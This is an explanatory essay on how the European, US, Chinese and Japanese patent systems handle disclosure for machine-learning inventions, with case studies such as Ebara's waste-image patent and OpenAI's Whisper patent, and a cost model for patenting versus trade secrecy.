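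The last gap was the training data, and the board's reasoning here best shows why such details matter. The owner said that a steelworks could simply record its normal operations. The board replied that steelworks try to keep their process as constant as possible, so normal records contain only small, random variations, and a model trained on them might learn accidental patterns. The patent also promised to help choose better linings, but if workers never change the type of brick, the model cannot learn what a different brick would do.

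The board concluded that the patent offered little more than the idea of linking inputs to outputs through a machine-learning "black box" and the assumption that this would work by itself.

An "invitation to a research programme" is therefore a description that states a goal but leaves the reader to discover whether and how it can be reached. The lack of direction matters more than the amount of work. Suppose an engineer has ten candidate measurements and no indication of which are useful. There are 1,023 possible combinations, even before the engineer chooses a model or a way to represent each measurement. Testing any one combination means collecting data, training a model and checking its predictions. If the patent included one working combination and some advice on adapting it, most of those tests would be unnecessary. EPO case law even allows some versions of an invention to fail, as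 long as the patent has enough information for a skilled person to find the ones that work with reasonable effort.

Some other applications had more basic gaps. Managing IP describes one, *T 606/21*, for a neural network that judged how similar two vehicle trajectories were but received only one trajectory when in use. The reader could not tell what the similarity score referred to.

### Waste images and the refusal to set criteria

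By 2025, opponents had started to treat these decisions as a checklist. The EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0048/24* concerned a patent owned by Ebara Environmental Plant, a Japanese company. Ebara's device would use pictures to estimate what is in an incinerator's waste pit, because waste burns more evenly if the operator knows this. In the main claim, one unit generates training data from images of the waste, another builds a model from the data, and a third puts a new image into the model to obtain "a value representing composition of the waste". The opponent, Hitachi Zosen Inova, argued that the patent failed the criteria from *T 161/18* and *T 1669/21*. The EPO's opposition division had upheld the patent, but the board revoked it in November 2025.

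Almost every part of the claim was open-ended. The input was "data of" an image, which could mean the raw picture, features extracted from it or just its average colour. The output could be the waste's water content, its density, the heat it gives off when it burns, or an index of flammability that one drawing showed in steps of 1%. As for the model, the description gave the relation

y = f(x, θ)

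where x is the input, y the output and θ the internal parameter that training adjusts. This is true of practically all machine learning. The description then listed several well-known and very different techniques. There was no particular combination of input, model and output anywhere in the patent, and no figure for accuracy.

Ebara argued that a skilled reader would know one way to do it. Human operators already sort waste by eye into high, medium and low heat value, and convolutional neural networks, a type suited to images, were known to recognise objects well, so, Ebara said, an engineer would only need to train such a network to copy the operators. A few weeks before the decision, Ebara filed an annex showing that this worked, with sample images, statistics on the training data, details of the algorithm and an accuracy evaluation.

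The board agreed that the annex was a very detailed example, but its details were not in the patent and were not all common knowledge. The example also could not support the whole claim, since nobody had shown how to get from three rough labels to an index with 1% steps, or to a different output such as water content. The board found the burden undue because the patent gave the engineer no guidance on where in the claimed range to start. It said that neither the breadth of the claim nor the effort of each test was a problem in itself.

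The annex would have been more useful to an auditor than anything in the patent. Ebara had it or could produce it, but it became public only because a competitor challenged the patent. EPO files are generally open to the public after publication, so the papers from a dispute can be worth reading even when the patent discloses little.

Ebara's attempts to narrow the claim didn't help. One version specified that the waste was "piled" in the pit, and others that the pit belonged to a waste treatment plant, but the input, output and model remained vague. A claim limited to raw images, three labels and a convolutional network would have been much closer to what Ebara said every engineer knew, although the board did not have to decide whether it would have passed.

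The opponent had drawn four criteria from the furnace case, *T 1669/21*: a specific example, a specific model, a specific set of inputs, and an explanation of how the invention works across the whole claim. The board declined to adopt them, reading them as illustrations of how much information was missing from that patent. It saw no reason to treat machine learning differently from other fields, where sufficiency depends on the individual case. It also found little in *T 161/18* to generalise from, because that decision did not explain in detail what information was missing or why.

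Its better argument was that the details of a machine-learning invention depend on each other. If the applicant clearly defines the inputs and outputs, a skilled person may be able to work out what kind of model is needed. They may also be able to infer suitable uses from a clearly defined model, or what the inputs must contain from a clearly defined use. A fixed list would require the applicant to disclose all of these even when one follows from another. This argument seems right as a matter of patent law. The EPO has given the refusal to set criteria some prominence by repeating it in its *Abstract on Article 083 EPC for the decision T0048/24 of 13.11.2025*.

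The European approach does not guarantee outsiders a minimum level of disclosure. A European patent may disclose the architecture, or the selection of training data, or neither if the rest of the description makes them obvious. Companies applying for patents can't be sure in advance how much disclosure is enough. The practical answer is probably to include at least one complete example with results. The board in *T 48/24* said that an example is not compulsory, but that one could have shown that the invention was workable and what accuracy to expect.

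### Google's distilled models

In the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 1425/21* (2024), an appeal over an application from Google failed because the claimed method lacked an inventive step. The decision often appears in lists of European refusals for poor disclosure, including the one in Managing IP, but that description is not quite accurate.

The application was for distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one so that it needs less memory. The large model first gives each possible answer a score, and the small model learns to reproduce the scores. To make the scores more informative, the method uses a "temperature", T:

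score for answer i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ (sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all answers j)

Here z is the model's raw value for an answer. Suppose the large model is given a picture of an apple and assigns raw values of 4 to apple, 2 to orange and 0 to banana. With T = 1, the scores are about 87%, 12% and 2%. With T = 4, they are about 51%, 31% and 19%, so the small model can learn more easily that the large one treats apples as more similar to oranges than to bananas. After training, the developer lowers T again to get sharper answers.

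Earlier researchers had replaced a group of classifiers with one smaller network. Google's claim differed in using temperature and requiring the second model to have fewer parameters. At the EPO, mathematics counts towards inventive step only if it contributes to a technical effect, and saving memory is not enough if the small model performs badly. Google said its small model would be as good as the large one, but the board did not believe this for every pair of models the claim covered, since some small networks are too simple for the task. The application did not explain how to set the temperature or what accuracy to expect, and it gave no results.

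Google also argued that its claim covered only pairs of models whose outputs matched. The board disagreed with this reading. It thought that, if the reading were correct, an engineer would have to find a suitable small model for any large model and any classification task, which would require "a separate research program". The board said that its decision "does not rely" on this objection, but the remarks are a good indication of how it would treat a similar claim that did require matching outputs.

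Google's lawyers told the board that a patent application should not have to include specific models and parameters, because the field moves so fast that they soon go out of date. Other developers are likely to share this view. An auditor would draw the opposite conclusion, because anyone trying to understand a system that still runs on an old model would need that model's parameters.

The line between the two grounds of refusal depends on the wording of the claim. The EPO's case-law summary *Repeatability* (2019) explains that if the claim itself includes an effect that the invention does not achieve, the objection is insufficient disclosure. If the effect is only part of the problem the applicant says it has solved, the failure counts against inventive step. A developer that deletes an accuracy figure from its European claim will therefore often still need evidence of that accuracy to show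 that the invention is not obvious. Mondaq's *Review of EPO software decisions in 2025* cites *T 1309/23* as a more recent example of how hard it can be to supply enough detail for a machine-learning invention.

### What the EPO asks of training data

Most applications never reach a board, and examiners follow the EPO's guidelines. In 2024 the office added a passage on training data to the guidelines, which the law firm EIP quotes in *Why US companies should encourage close collaboration between their US and European attorneys*. If the technical effect depends on particular characteristics of the training data, the applicant must disclose those needed to reproduce the effect, unless a skilled person could work them out without undue burden. But in general, "there is no need to disclose the specific training dataset itself".

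Suppose the image company's training method works only if the unlabelled pictures come from the same kind of camera as the labelled ones. The company would have to say so in its specification. It would not have to attach the pictures, say where it got them or reveal whether anyone consented to their use, because a reader doesn't need any of that to repeat the method with other pictures.

Some US lawyers have complained that the passage is ambiguous enough to make clients doubt whether to file AI patent applications in Europe. EIP regards the passage as a fairly straightforward application of existing law. The case law supports EIP on the principle, but the complaint is partly justified in practice, since a developer may not know which characteristics of its data produce the effect. Finding out can take extra training runs with parts of the data removed.

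The European Patent Office's 2026 guidelines were due to take effect on 1 April 2026 (Mathys & Squire, *European Patent Office previews the 2026 Guidelines for Examination*, 2026). According to Marks & Clerk's *2026 EPO Guidelines*, the new text on sufficiency requires applicants to describe mathematical methods and training datasets in enough detail for a skilled person to get the stated results repeatedly, across the scope of the claims. If a claim states a purpose or technical effect, the application must make it "credible" that the invention can achieve it. This gives examiners a reason to ask for test results, though the guidelines do not demand comprehensive proof.

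### China: separate rules for building and applying a model

China's patent law also requires a description that is clear and complete enough for a skilled person to carry out the invention. The China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), which runs the patent office, explains how this requirement applies to AI in amended examination guidelines that took effect on 1 January 2026.

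The rules distinguish between two kinds of invention. When the invention is the construction or training of a model, the applicant should generally describe the model's necessary modules, layers or connections, and the specific steps and parameters needed to train it. When the invention applies a model or algorithm in a particular field, the applicant should generally explain how the model or algorithm is combined with that field, and how the inputs and outputs are set up to show the relationship between them.

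The image company is on the first side of this line because it invented a training method, so it would have to describe the steps, the confidence cut-off and any part of the network the method needs. A hospital supplier that uses a standard network to find tumours is on the second side. It could say less about the network's layers, but would have to explain why the images and patient data it feeds in should reveal a tumour. Ebara's patent would probably have had trouble here too, because it covered almost any relationship between a picture and a property of waste.

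The guidelines include examples of both sufficient and insufficient disclosure. In one example, a method for generating facial features uses a neural network with a spatial transformer, a component that adjusts the position or angle of the face in an image. The applicant did not say where in the network the component goes, but the guidelines treat the disclosure as sufficient because a skilled person knows that it can go in various places.

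The other example is a method for predicting cancer from blood tests and facial images. The disclosure is insufficient because the applicant did not identify which blood results matter, and existing knowledge did not establish that facial features are related to malignant tumours. The new rules have been in force for less than a year, so these examples are the clearest guide to how examiners should apply them.

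CNIPA presents the disclosure rules as an answer to the "black box" problem, in which an AI model's opacity can leave a description too thin for anyone to reproduce the invention. The rules do address that problem, but like the US rules, they do not require applicants to explain why a trained model gives a particular answer.

An older Chinese dispute shows that general disclosure law can be fairly forgiving to AI developers. Shanghai Zhizhen, the company behind the chatbot Xiao i Robot, sued Apple over its assistant Siri, and Apple tried to have Zhizhen's patent invalidated. In 2015 the Beijing High People's Court sided with Apple, finding that the patent did not properly explain how the chatbot would provide games, one of its claimed functions. The Supreme People's Court reversed the judgment in 2020, reasoning that the applicant could write less about features that did not distinguish the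 invention from earlier technology. The new guidelines are compatible with this approach, since they require only the "necessary" parts of a model.

The 2026 guidelines also tell examiners to look at how an AI invention collects data, manages labels, sets rules and makes decisions or recommendations. Under Chinese law, the invention cannot be patented if any of these breaks the law, offends social morality or harms the public interest. For example, a system to help a shop sell mattresses cannot be patented if it gathers customers' facial information without their consent. Nor can a method for building a driverless-car model that uses pedestrians' age and sex to decide whom to protect when a collision is unavoidable.

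This legality check comes closer to an auditor's concerns than anything in the US, European or Japanese disclosure rules. However, the examiner mostly judges what the applicant chose to write and does not inspect the dataset. A company that scraped its pictures unlawfully might describe them only as "a set of labelled images", which may well be enough for a skilled person to carry out the method. The check gives the company a reason to be vague about the source, and the disclosure rule does not clearly require it to be more specific.

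### Japan: when can an examiner presume a link?

The Japan Patent Office (JPO) applies its general rules on enablement and claim support to AI inventions, and explains them through hypothetical applications. In its 2019 AI examples, the main test is whether there is a correlation or similar relationship between the inputs and outputs in the training data. An applicant can establish this with an explanation or statistics in the description, or by reporting the performance of a model it actually trained. It needs neither if a skilled person would presume the relationship from common technical knowledge.

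One of the Japan Patent Office's examples is an application for a system that estimates the sugar content of vegetables from a picture of the person who grew them. The applicant says that a model can learn the relationship from faces and measured sugar levels, but gives no evidence that the relationship exists. Common knowledge does not suggest one either, so the application fails. An engineer could easily build and train the system, but it would not work, and the office treats that as a disclosure problem.

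In a second example, software predicts a product's sales from online advertising and web mentions of the product. The examiner can presume that these are related to sales, so the applicant does not have to prove it with data. The JPO reaches the same result for a car that uses a trained model to judge from images of the driver whether the driver is ready to take over the controls.

The example on body weight shows how the presumption affects how broad a claim can be. The system estimates a person's weight from their height and a picture of their face. The description includes statistics showing that the angle of the jaw line correlates with body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so the system can calculate weight from the angle and the height. A claim limited to the jaw-line angle therefore passes. A broader claim to any feature of the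 face's shape fails, because the applicant has not shown that other features, such as the nose or forehead, correlate with BMI.

The JPO takes the same approach to a model that uses changes in human cells to predict how often a substance causes allergies. The applicant tested the model for contact dermatitis, a skin reaction, using particular measurements of the cells. The applicant can claim predictions of contact dermatitis from those measurements, but not predictions of allergies in general.

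In another JPO example, a model helped to design an adhesive by predicting that its composition would have certain properties. The JPO considers the application insufficient because the applicant neither made and tested the adhesive nor showed that the model's predictions were accurate enough to replace testing. An applicant who wants to use a model's predictions as evidence must therefore show that the model is reliable, which may require publishing some performance results.

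The presumption makes sense for examiners, who would otherwise have to demand data for relationships that everyone accepts. But auditors sometimes most need evidence for those same relationships. An examiner might presume that employment history is related to job performance and let an applicant for a CV-screening patent omit the data. The Amazon tool that disadvantaged women also relied on a plausible relationship of this kind.

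### The four systems compared

The practical differences between the offices are smaller than their written rules suggest, because a developer usually writes one specification and files it, in translation, wherever it wants protection. If it wants a patent from the EPO, the US version will normally contain the European level of detail too. A developer that files only in the United States doesn't have this reason to include more detail.

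A developer can also add test results when it files abroad, usually within a year of its first application, although the added material gets only the later filing date. The foreign version may therefore be more informative than the original.

None of the three offices routinely requires applicants to submit training data or a trained model. The European and Japanese cases focus on whether the invention would work, while the Chinese rules specify more of what the applicant should disclose.

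| | United States | EPO | China | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | No specific rule; naming the inputs and the training method was enough for a conventional model in *Kirti* | The characteristics needed to reproduce the effect, but not usually the dataset | For an applied model, the inputs, the outputs and how they relate | Evidence that inputs and outputs are related, unless common knowledge supplies it |
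| Architecture | Any suitable known model will do, unless the model is the inventive part | Depends on the case; its absence counted against the furnace and waste patents | The necessary modules, layers or connections, if the invention is the building or training of a model | A known type of model is generally enough if the relationship is clear |
| Working example | Optional, but one of the *Wands* factors | Optional, but a broad claim without one is at risk | No fixed rule; the cancer example suggests that evidence matters where a relationship is in doubt | Statistics or test results, if the examiner cannot presume the relationship |
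| Weights | Not normally required, though the examiner in *Lev* listed them among the missing items | Not among the gaps that the boards identified | No express duty; the "parameters" needed for training are more naturally settings than learned weights | The worked examples do not call for them |
| Stated purpose | The applicant must enable any result that it puts in the claim | A purpose or effect in the claim must be credible | The applicant must explain how the model fits the field, and the use must be lawful and ethical | The description must support the whole range of predictions that the applicant claims |

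## What does a patent that meets the rules reveal about a trained model?

A developer can meet the rules of all four patent offices and still leave an outsider with an incomplete picture of its model. Reading one granted patent against the auditor's checklist is the simplest way to see what is missing. Most OpenAI patents concern product features, but US patent 12,079,587, *Multi-task automatic speech recognition system* (2024), concerns a trained model, Whisper, which turns recorded speech into text and can translate it into English. OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022, applied for the patent on 18 April 2023 and received it on 3 September 2024.

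The main claim covers a way of using the model. A system uses a transformer trained on recordings paired with transcripts, some in the speaker's own language and some translated. It gives the model one marker for the language and another for the task, such as transcribing or translating. The model then predicts time stamps along with the words unless a further marker turns them off. OpenAI filed a specification with 19 tables and six appendices, but a fairly short one would probably have been enough to support the claim, which doesn't specify an accuracy figure or a minimum amount of data.

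### The checklist applied

| What an auditor wants | What the specification gives | What it leaves open | What it omits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query access | Nothing | Nothing | All of it, since a document cannot give access to a system |
| Weights | How many there are in each of five model sizes, from 39 million to 1.55 billion | Nothing | The weights themselves |
| Training data | 681,070 hours of audio, the hours per language and the filtering steps | How to obtain recordings; segments of 10 to 60 seconds, or longer | The sources, and whether the speakers or owners agreed |
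| Training procedure | Layers, widths, batch size, learning rates and number of updates | "Any suitable hyperparameters" will do instead | Training code and the random seed |
| Evaluation results | Error rates on named English datasets and in dozens of other languages | The claims also cover models that do worse | Error rates by speakers' age or sex |
| Known failures | Several, including one in the training data | Workarounds with adjustable thresholds | Anything OpenAI learned after filing |
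| Deployment details | Example devices, from smartwatches to workstations | Almost any use of speech recognition | Actual customers, uses and human checks |
| Changes since release | One improved version of the largest model | Nothing | Every later version |

The architecture and training settings are precise enough for an engineer to check them against each other. OpenAI trained the first large model for 1,048,576 updates of 256 audio segments each, or about 268 million segments in total. It trained the improved version for 655,360 updates of 1,024 segments each, or about 671 million. That is 2.5 times as many, which matches the increase OpenAI reports elsewhere in the text.

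The description of the training data is much less useful. It explains the filtering well: OpenAI removed transcripts that showed signs of being machine-written, such as having no commas or being all in capitals. It used one program to identify the spoken language and another to identify the language of the transcript, and dropped pairs that didn't match, except where the transcript was an English translation. But for the source of the recordings, the description refers readers to an appendix of datasets "usable to generate the model", and that appendix lists the datasets OpenAI used for testing. According to another passage, OpenAI did not train on them. OpenAI's announcement of Whisper describes the data only as "collected from the web".

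The test results would interest an auditor most. They use the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

On one multilingual set of recordings, the improved large model has an error rate of 3.0% for Spanish and 140.3% for Amharic. The rate can exceed 100% because a model can add words that nobody spoke. On recordings from the European Parliament, the model's error rate is 7.0% for English overall and 18.6% for a set of accented English. The two English sets contain different speeches, so accent may not explain the whole difference, but an outsider would want to investigate it.

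OpenAI also reports a likely cause of the differences between languages, which is how much training data each one has. It estimates that the error rate roughly halves each time the hours of training data for a language grow 16-fold. Together with the chart of hours per language, this partly answers the auditor's question about where a bias comes from.

The reported failures are just as specific. The training set had 9,000 hours of speech labeled as Welsh with English translations, more than for French or Spanish. OpenAI found that most of it was English speech that its software had mistaken for Welsh. The model also tended to get stuck repeating itself in long recordings. It tried to name the person speaking until OpenAI trained it further on transcripts without speakers' names, a behavior that an auditor concerned with privacy might never have thought to test for.

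### Where the detail came from

Nearly all of this was already public. Radford, Kim and four colleagues published the research paper behind Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, in December 2022, 21 months before the patent came out. OpenAI had also released the model weights and the code for running them. The patent reproduces whole passages of the paper word for word and incorporates the rest by reference, so the paper legally counts as part of the specification. But US rules don't let an applicant rely on a journal article in this way for anything the disclosure duties require, which may be why OpenAI's lawyers copied so much into the text.

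On some points the patent is less informative than the paper. Auditors often ask whether test material got into the training set. Radford and Kim write that they removed duplicates between the training data and one test set, a collection of TED talks, because they thought overlap was likely there. The patent says only that such a comparison "can be performed", which leaves open whether anyone performed it.

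The patent also appears to contain a drafting mistake. Whisper cuts sound into 25-millisecond windows and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring windows overlap by 15 milliseconds. The patent gives the overlap as 10 milliseconds. A reader who followed it literally would start a window every 15 milliseconds and feed the model 2,000 slices of sound for each half-minute instead of 3,000. A competent engineer could still train a working model that way, so the mistake probably wouldn't affect the patent's validity.

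OpenAI's patent on generating images from text followed a similar course. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) described a method in which one model turns a caption into a numerical summary of an image and a second turns the summary into a picture. Justia's *Patents by Inventor Casey Chu* lists a US patent on a method of this kind, filed on 30 March 2023, with the paper's five authors as inventors. That was just within the year that US law gives inventors to apply after publishing their own work. European law has no general grace period, so a developer that publishes first normally loses the chance of a European patent.

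OpenAI's product patents tend to be vaguer. *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024), a post on the IPKat blog by the patent attorney Rose Hughes, looked at the nine that the US patent office had granted by August 2024. Most of them cover uses such as editing text or writing code. Hughes found that the descriptions "just broadly describe" the architecture and training methods and give examples of use. One claim depends on "user instructions", and a reader commented that leaving such a term unexplained would raise a serious sufficiency problem in Europe.

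### Why the gaps are lawful

The first gap in the Whisper patent, the missing sources, follows from the rule that a specification only has to teach the claimed invention. A reader could use any large collection of recordings with transcripts instead of OpenAI's. The amount of data does matter. OpenAI trained a medium-sized model on 3,405 hours and got an average error rate of 30.5% in English, compared with 9.9% for a model of the same size trained on the full set. The model trained on less data could hardly translate. An examiner applying the EPO's guidelines might therefore insist on the number of hours, which OpenAI gives, but would have little reason to ask who made the recordings.

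OpenAI also says near the start that it has not described well-known methods in detail. The general architecture "can resemble" the one in the 2017 paper that introduced transformers, and an engineer is expected to know that paper. For the same reason, an applicant doesn't have to supply training code or a random seed.

Patents may also lawfully include prophetic examples, which describe work that hasn't been carried out, and here the verbs are the main clue to which examples are prophetic. OpenAI writes that its models "were trained" with particular settings, and it measured their translations into English. It also writes that a model "can be configured" to translate from many languages into many others, but nothing in the results shows that OpenAI had built that version. An outsider who skimmed the text could wrongly conclude that Whisper translates from French into Korean.

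Some passages are not about Whisper. Near the end, the patent lists models that the system might include, among them linear regression and several methods from game-playing AI. It also has a sentence about producing numerical representations of text and code, which appears to be left over from another application. Patent lawyers reuse general material like this to keep their options open. This does no legal harm, but an outsider who searches patents for a technique will find many whose owners never used it.

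A patent also doesn't have to identify the product that uses the invention. The Whisper patent does, because OpenAI copied tables that include the model's name. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), an analysis by a patent research company, found that many of OpenAI's patents refer to a "generative response engine" and do not mention ChatGPT. US law gives owners some incentive to mark products with patent numbers, since an owner that sells unmarked products may lose damages for past infringement. But marking is voluntary, and the incentive does not apply to patents that claim only a method. Even when a product is marked, the reader learns only that the owner thinks a claim covers it. Any feature of the product that the claim doesn't mention could differ from the specification.

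The text also stays as it was on the filing date. In November 2023, while the application was pending, OpenAI released a third version of the large Whisper model, which divides sound into 128 frequency bands instead of the 80 used by earlier models. The patent, issued ten months later, still gives 80 as its example. OpenAI had no duty to correct this, and the bar on new matter would have stopped it from adding the new version to that application.

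### Same text, different model

An engineer who follows the Whisper patent as closely as possible, using the same architecture, settings and hours of training audio, will still produce a different model.

The engineer's weights would differ mainly because the engineer has to collect their own recordings, and a model trained on more sermons and fewer podcasts will make different mistakes. But the weights would differ even with identical recordings. Training begins with random numbers, and the patent gives the method for drawing them but not the numbers themselves. The training program also makes random choices as it runs. It normally shuffles the segments, and it adds the preceding text to a training example half the time. In the improved version, it also hides parts of the sound and skips some layers at random.

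Even a developer that recorded every random choice might not get the same weights twice. OpenAI trained Whisper on many processors at once, using numbers with only about three significant digits, and at that precision the order of addition can change the answer. For example, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048, because the number format has no 2,049. Adding another 1 gives 2,048 again, but adding the two ones first and then 2,048 gives 2,050. Processors that finish their work in a slightly different order each time produce tiny differences of this kind, which can grow large over a million updates. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training.

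Different weights do not always mean different behaviour. Take a very small network:

output = a × h(b × x) + c × h(d × x)

Here x is the input, a, b, c and d are weights, and h is a fixed function. Swapping a with c and b with d may change all four weights, but the output stays the same for every input. Large networks have an enormous number of such swaps, so an auditor should compare two models' outputs and not just their weights.

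Two models with the same average accuracy can still give different answers. If each gets 5% of words wrong on the same recordings, they might make the same mistakes and agree everywhere, or make mistakes in entirely different places and disagree on 10% of words. If the recording is of a court hearing, it matters which model the court used, and testing the engineer's rebuilt copy cannot establish what the original would have written.

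Researchers have tried to rebuild Whisper. Peng, Tian and colleagues (2023), a team of 16 from Carnegie Mellon University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Honda, describe one attempt in *Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data*. They had OpenAI's paper and its released models, but complained that the full process, from data collection to training, was not publicly accessible. They trained a model of the same general kind on public recordings, with about a quarter as many hours of audio as OpenAI had used. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, later trained its own family of speech models from a pool of three million hours of audio and reported accuracy competitive with Whisper's. It released the weights, code and data, and described models trained on undisclosed data as "unreproducible".

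A patent examiner could reasonably regard both projects as evidence that Whisper's disclosure was good enough, since skilled people built working systems of the same type. Ai2 would say it had to build its own system because the disclosure was not good enough. They differ because "reproduce" can mean either building a system of the same type or recreating the original model. The difference matters little for Whisper, because an auditor can download and test the original weights. Most commercial models can't be downloaded, so a patent reader can only build a system of the same type.

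### The eighteen-month delay

A developer that files its first application for an invention on 6 December 2026 can expect the patent office to publish it soon after 6 June 2028. By then the developer will have released six more models if it releases one every three months, or about 13 if it releases one every six weeks, as leading developers now sometimes do. The specification may still explain a method that the newest model uses, but readers will not be able to tell from the specification whether that model uses it.

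The delay can be longer than 18 months if measured from the invention's first use. In the United States, a developer might release a product and apply for the patent nearly a year later, so the application would appear nearly two and a half years after the product. For Whisper, the gap between release and publication was just under two years. PatentVest estimated in July 2026 that everything OpenAI had filed since about early 2025 was still unpublished.

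A developer can start with a provisional application, a cheaper first filing that the US office does not examine, and file a full one within a year. The 18 months before publication run from the first filing, so a provisional from December 2026 and a full application from December 2027 still lead to publication in June 2028. The published text may then be only six months old.

A fast grant can make a patent public sooner, because the US office publishes every patent it grants. The IPKat found that OpenAI had received some of its patents within nine or ten months, partly by filing directly in the United States and, in some cases, without relying on an earlier application. The US office also offers faster examination for an extra fee. If a developer filed on 6 December 2026 and got a patent ten months later, the public could read it in October 2027, eight months earlier than usual. The Whisper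 patent took about 16 months, so it was granted roughly six weeks before the application would normally have been published. Hughes suspects that OpenAI wants patents it can enforce or use in licensing negotiations, which would make earlier disclosure a by-product.

Requests for nonpublication keep an application's text secret until grant. A developer that has already ruled out a European patent by publishing a paper gives up less than others by making one. In biotechnology and organic chemistry, applicants withheld about 6% of applications from publication through 2002, according to a National Academies report. That figure is old and from another field, so the rate among AI developers today could be quite different. Outsiders can't simply count the hidden applications, and those that fail are never published.

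### Do researchers learn anything from patents?

Many legal scholars think hardly anyone reads patents for their technical content. Lisa Ouellette's article *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (2012) reports that even scholars who defend disclosure as a reason for granting patents concede that other innovators get little technical use out of them in practice. Ouellette, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the work on disclosure puzzles, tested this view by surveying 211 nanotechnology researchers.

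Ouellette reported on the patent blog IPWatchdog (2013) that 64% of the nanotechnology researchers she surveyed had read at least one patent. Of those who read patents for scientific rather than legal reasons, 60% said they had found useful technical information. She chose nanotechnology partly because she had done her doctorate in it, and partly because it had an active scientific literature, which should make patents less necessary. Machine learning also has an active scientific literature.

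The result is better than sceptics would predict, but two in five scientific readers still found nothing useful. Respondents judged usefulness for themselves, and people with an opinion about patents may have been more likely to answer. In an earlier survey that Ouellette cites, 62% of American respondents said scientific publications had been moderately or very important to a recent project, and fewer said so of patents. Among Japanese respondents, patents were the most important source by a wide margin.

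Companies report more enthusiasm. In a 2003 EPO survey cited by the trade magazine Research Information, more than 80% of companies called the information in patents important or very important. However, a company can value patents for showing what its rivals own and where they are investing, without learning how to build anything. According to the same article, applicants write descriptions that reveal only what the law requires, in complicated legal language and under vague titles such as "thermoplastic resin composition". The term "generative response engine" would cause the same trouble for an auditor searching for a patent on a particular model.

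The experiments reported in a patent may also be wrong. Freilich, a law professor who has studied whether others can replicate the experiments in patents, found only one earlier scholar who had considered this possibility, and he had not estimated how often it happens. Her concern comes from science more broadly, particularly cancer research, where attempts to repeat published experiments have often failed. The Whisper patent's results are fairly easy to check. It names the test datasets, down to the numbers of the 16 podcast episodes it kept from one of them, and anyone can run the public weights on them. Without the weights, readers would have to trust the reported error rates.

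*Who reads patents?* (Ouellette, 2017), a later survey across several fields, found that researchers in biotechnology and chemistry turn to patents for technical information more than other researchers do. It also found that few researchers avoid reading patents for legal reasons, although US courts can increase the damages against someone who knowingly infringes a patent. A plausible reason for the difference between fields is that a patent on a new drug usually gives the structure of the molecule, and a chemist who makes that molecule has the same drug as the inventor. The Whisper patent gives the number of weights but not their values, which a reader would need to have the same model.

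## Do disclosure rules push AI developers towards trade secrecy?

A developer can choose not to file a patent application if it thinks even a thin specification would reveal too much to its rivals. One reader who commented on the IPKat's 2024 post about OpenAI expected this to happen often, because they believed that an AI patent must disclose the training data as well as the model and doubted that many applicants would share such a valuable asset. None of the four offices applies a rule that strict, and even the EPO does not generally require the dataset. But every patent discloses something, so the developer still has to judge whether the protection is worth it.

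### The choice as a small calculation

Leaving out legal fees, a developer gains from filing when

q × d × G > L

Here q is the chance that the patent holds up, d is the chance of detecting infringement, G is the extra profit from exclusivity compared with keeping the invention secret, and L is the loss from what rivals learn. G is multiplied by q and d because a patent is worth little if a court cancels it or the owner never notices the copying. L is not multiplied by either because the patent office normally publishes the application even if it refuses the patent.

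Suppose a developer finds a better way to train models, and nobody outside the company can see it in use. If q is 0.5, d is 0.1, G is $100 million and L is $10 million, the expected gain from filing (q × d × G) is $5 million. That is less than L, so the developer should keep the method secret. Now suppose the invention is a product feature that every customer can see. G and q are the same, but d is 0.9, and L is only $2 million because rivals can learn most of how it works by using the product. The expected gain is $45 million, which is more than L, so the developer should file.

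Suppose a stricter disclosure rule doubles L. The table adds a third hypothetical case, a method of speeding up a model's answers that leaves a faint pattern in how quickly the words arrive, so d is 0.3.

| Invention | Expected gain | L now | Decision now | L doubled | Decision under the stricter rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden training method | $5 million | $10 million | Keep secret | $20 million | Keep secret |
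| Visible product feature | $45 million | $2 million | File | $4 million | File |
| Partly visible method | $15 million | $10 million | File | $20 million | Keep secret |

The stricter rule changes only the decision about the partly visible method. With L at $10 million, the developer files if its chance of detecting infringement is above 20%. Doubling L raises that threshold to 40%, so only inventions with a detection chance between 20% and 40% move into secrecy. The developer would not have patented the hidden method under either rule, and the public would get a better description of the visible feature.

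A stricter disclosure rule could also raise q, the chance that a patent survives a challenge, because a patent with a full specification is harder to invalidate. Wyeth had a $107.5 million verdict overturned because its specification disclosed too little. If a fuller specification raised q from 0.5 to 0.7 for the partly visible method, the expected gain from filing would be $21 million, and the developer would choose a patent over secrecy.

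A US applicant that requests nonpublication bears L only if the office grants the patent. If the office grants 70% of such applications, an L of $10 million becomes an expected $7 million, and the detection threshold falls from 20% to 14%. The applicant must also give up patents in Europe and most other places.

The formula also treats secrecy as safe, but a rival may find the same method and patent it. Since 2011, US law has reduced that risk by giving a defence to companies that were already using the method commercially at least a year before the rival applied. A company that keeps a method secret can also lose the right to patent it. In *Celanese v. International Trade Commission* (2024), the Federal Circuit held that a company could not patent a secret manufacturing process after selling the product for more than a year. A developer that sells access to a model trained by a secret method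 may well face the same one-year limit, so it has to choose between patenting and secrecy early, when it knows least about G.

### What the companies file

OpenAI filed 27 US AI patent applications in 2025 and Anthropic filed 7, compared with 682 from Samsung, 671 from Google and 585 from Microsoft, according to *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) by the patent data company IFI CLAIMS. IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* gives worldwide totals from the same research: 35 for OpenAI, 8 for Anthropic, and none for the Chinese developer DeepSeek or for xAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX.

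According to WIPO's 2026 figures, the number of generative AI patent families published in a year doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. A patent family groups the applications filed in different countries for one invention. Google had 1,083 families in total, Microsoft 865 and Nvidia 497, while OpenAI had 35 filings as of late 2025. WIPO describes OpenAI's filings as covering particular product features, such as image generation and text editing, and not the underlying model architectures. It infers that OpenAI still relies mainly on trade secrets and speed.

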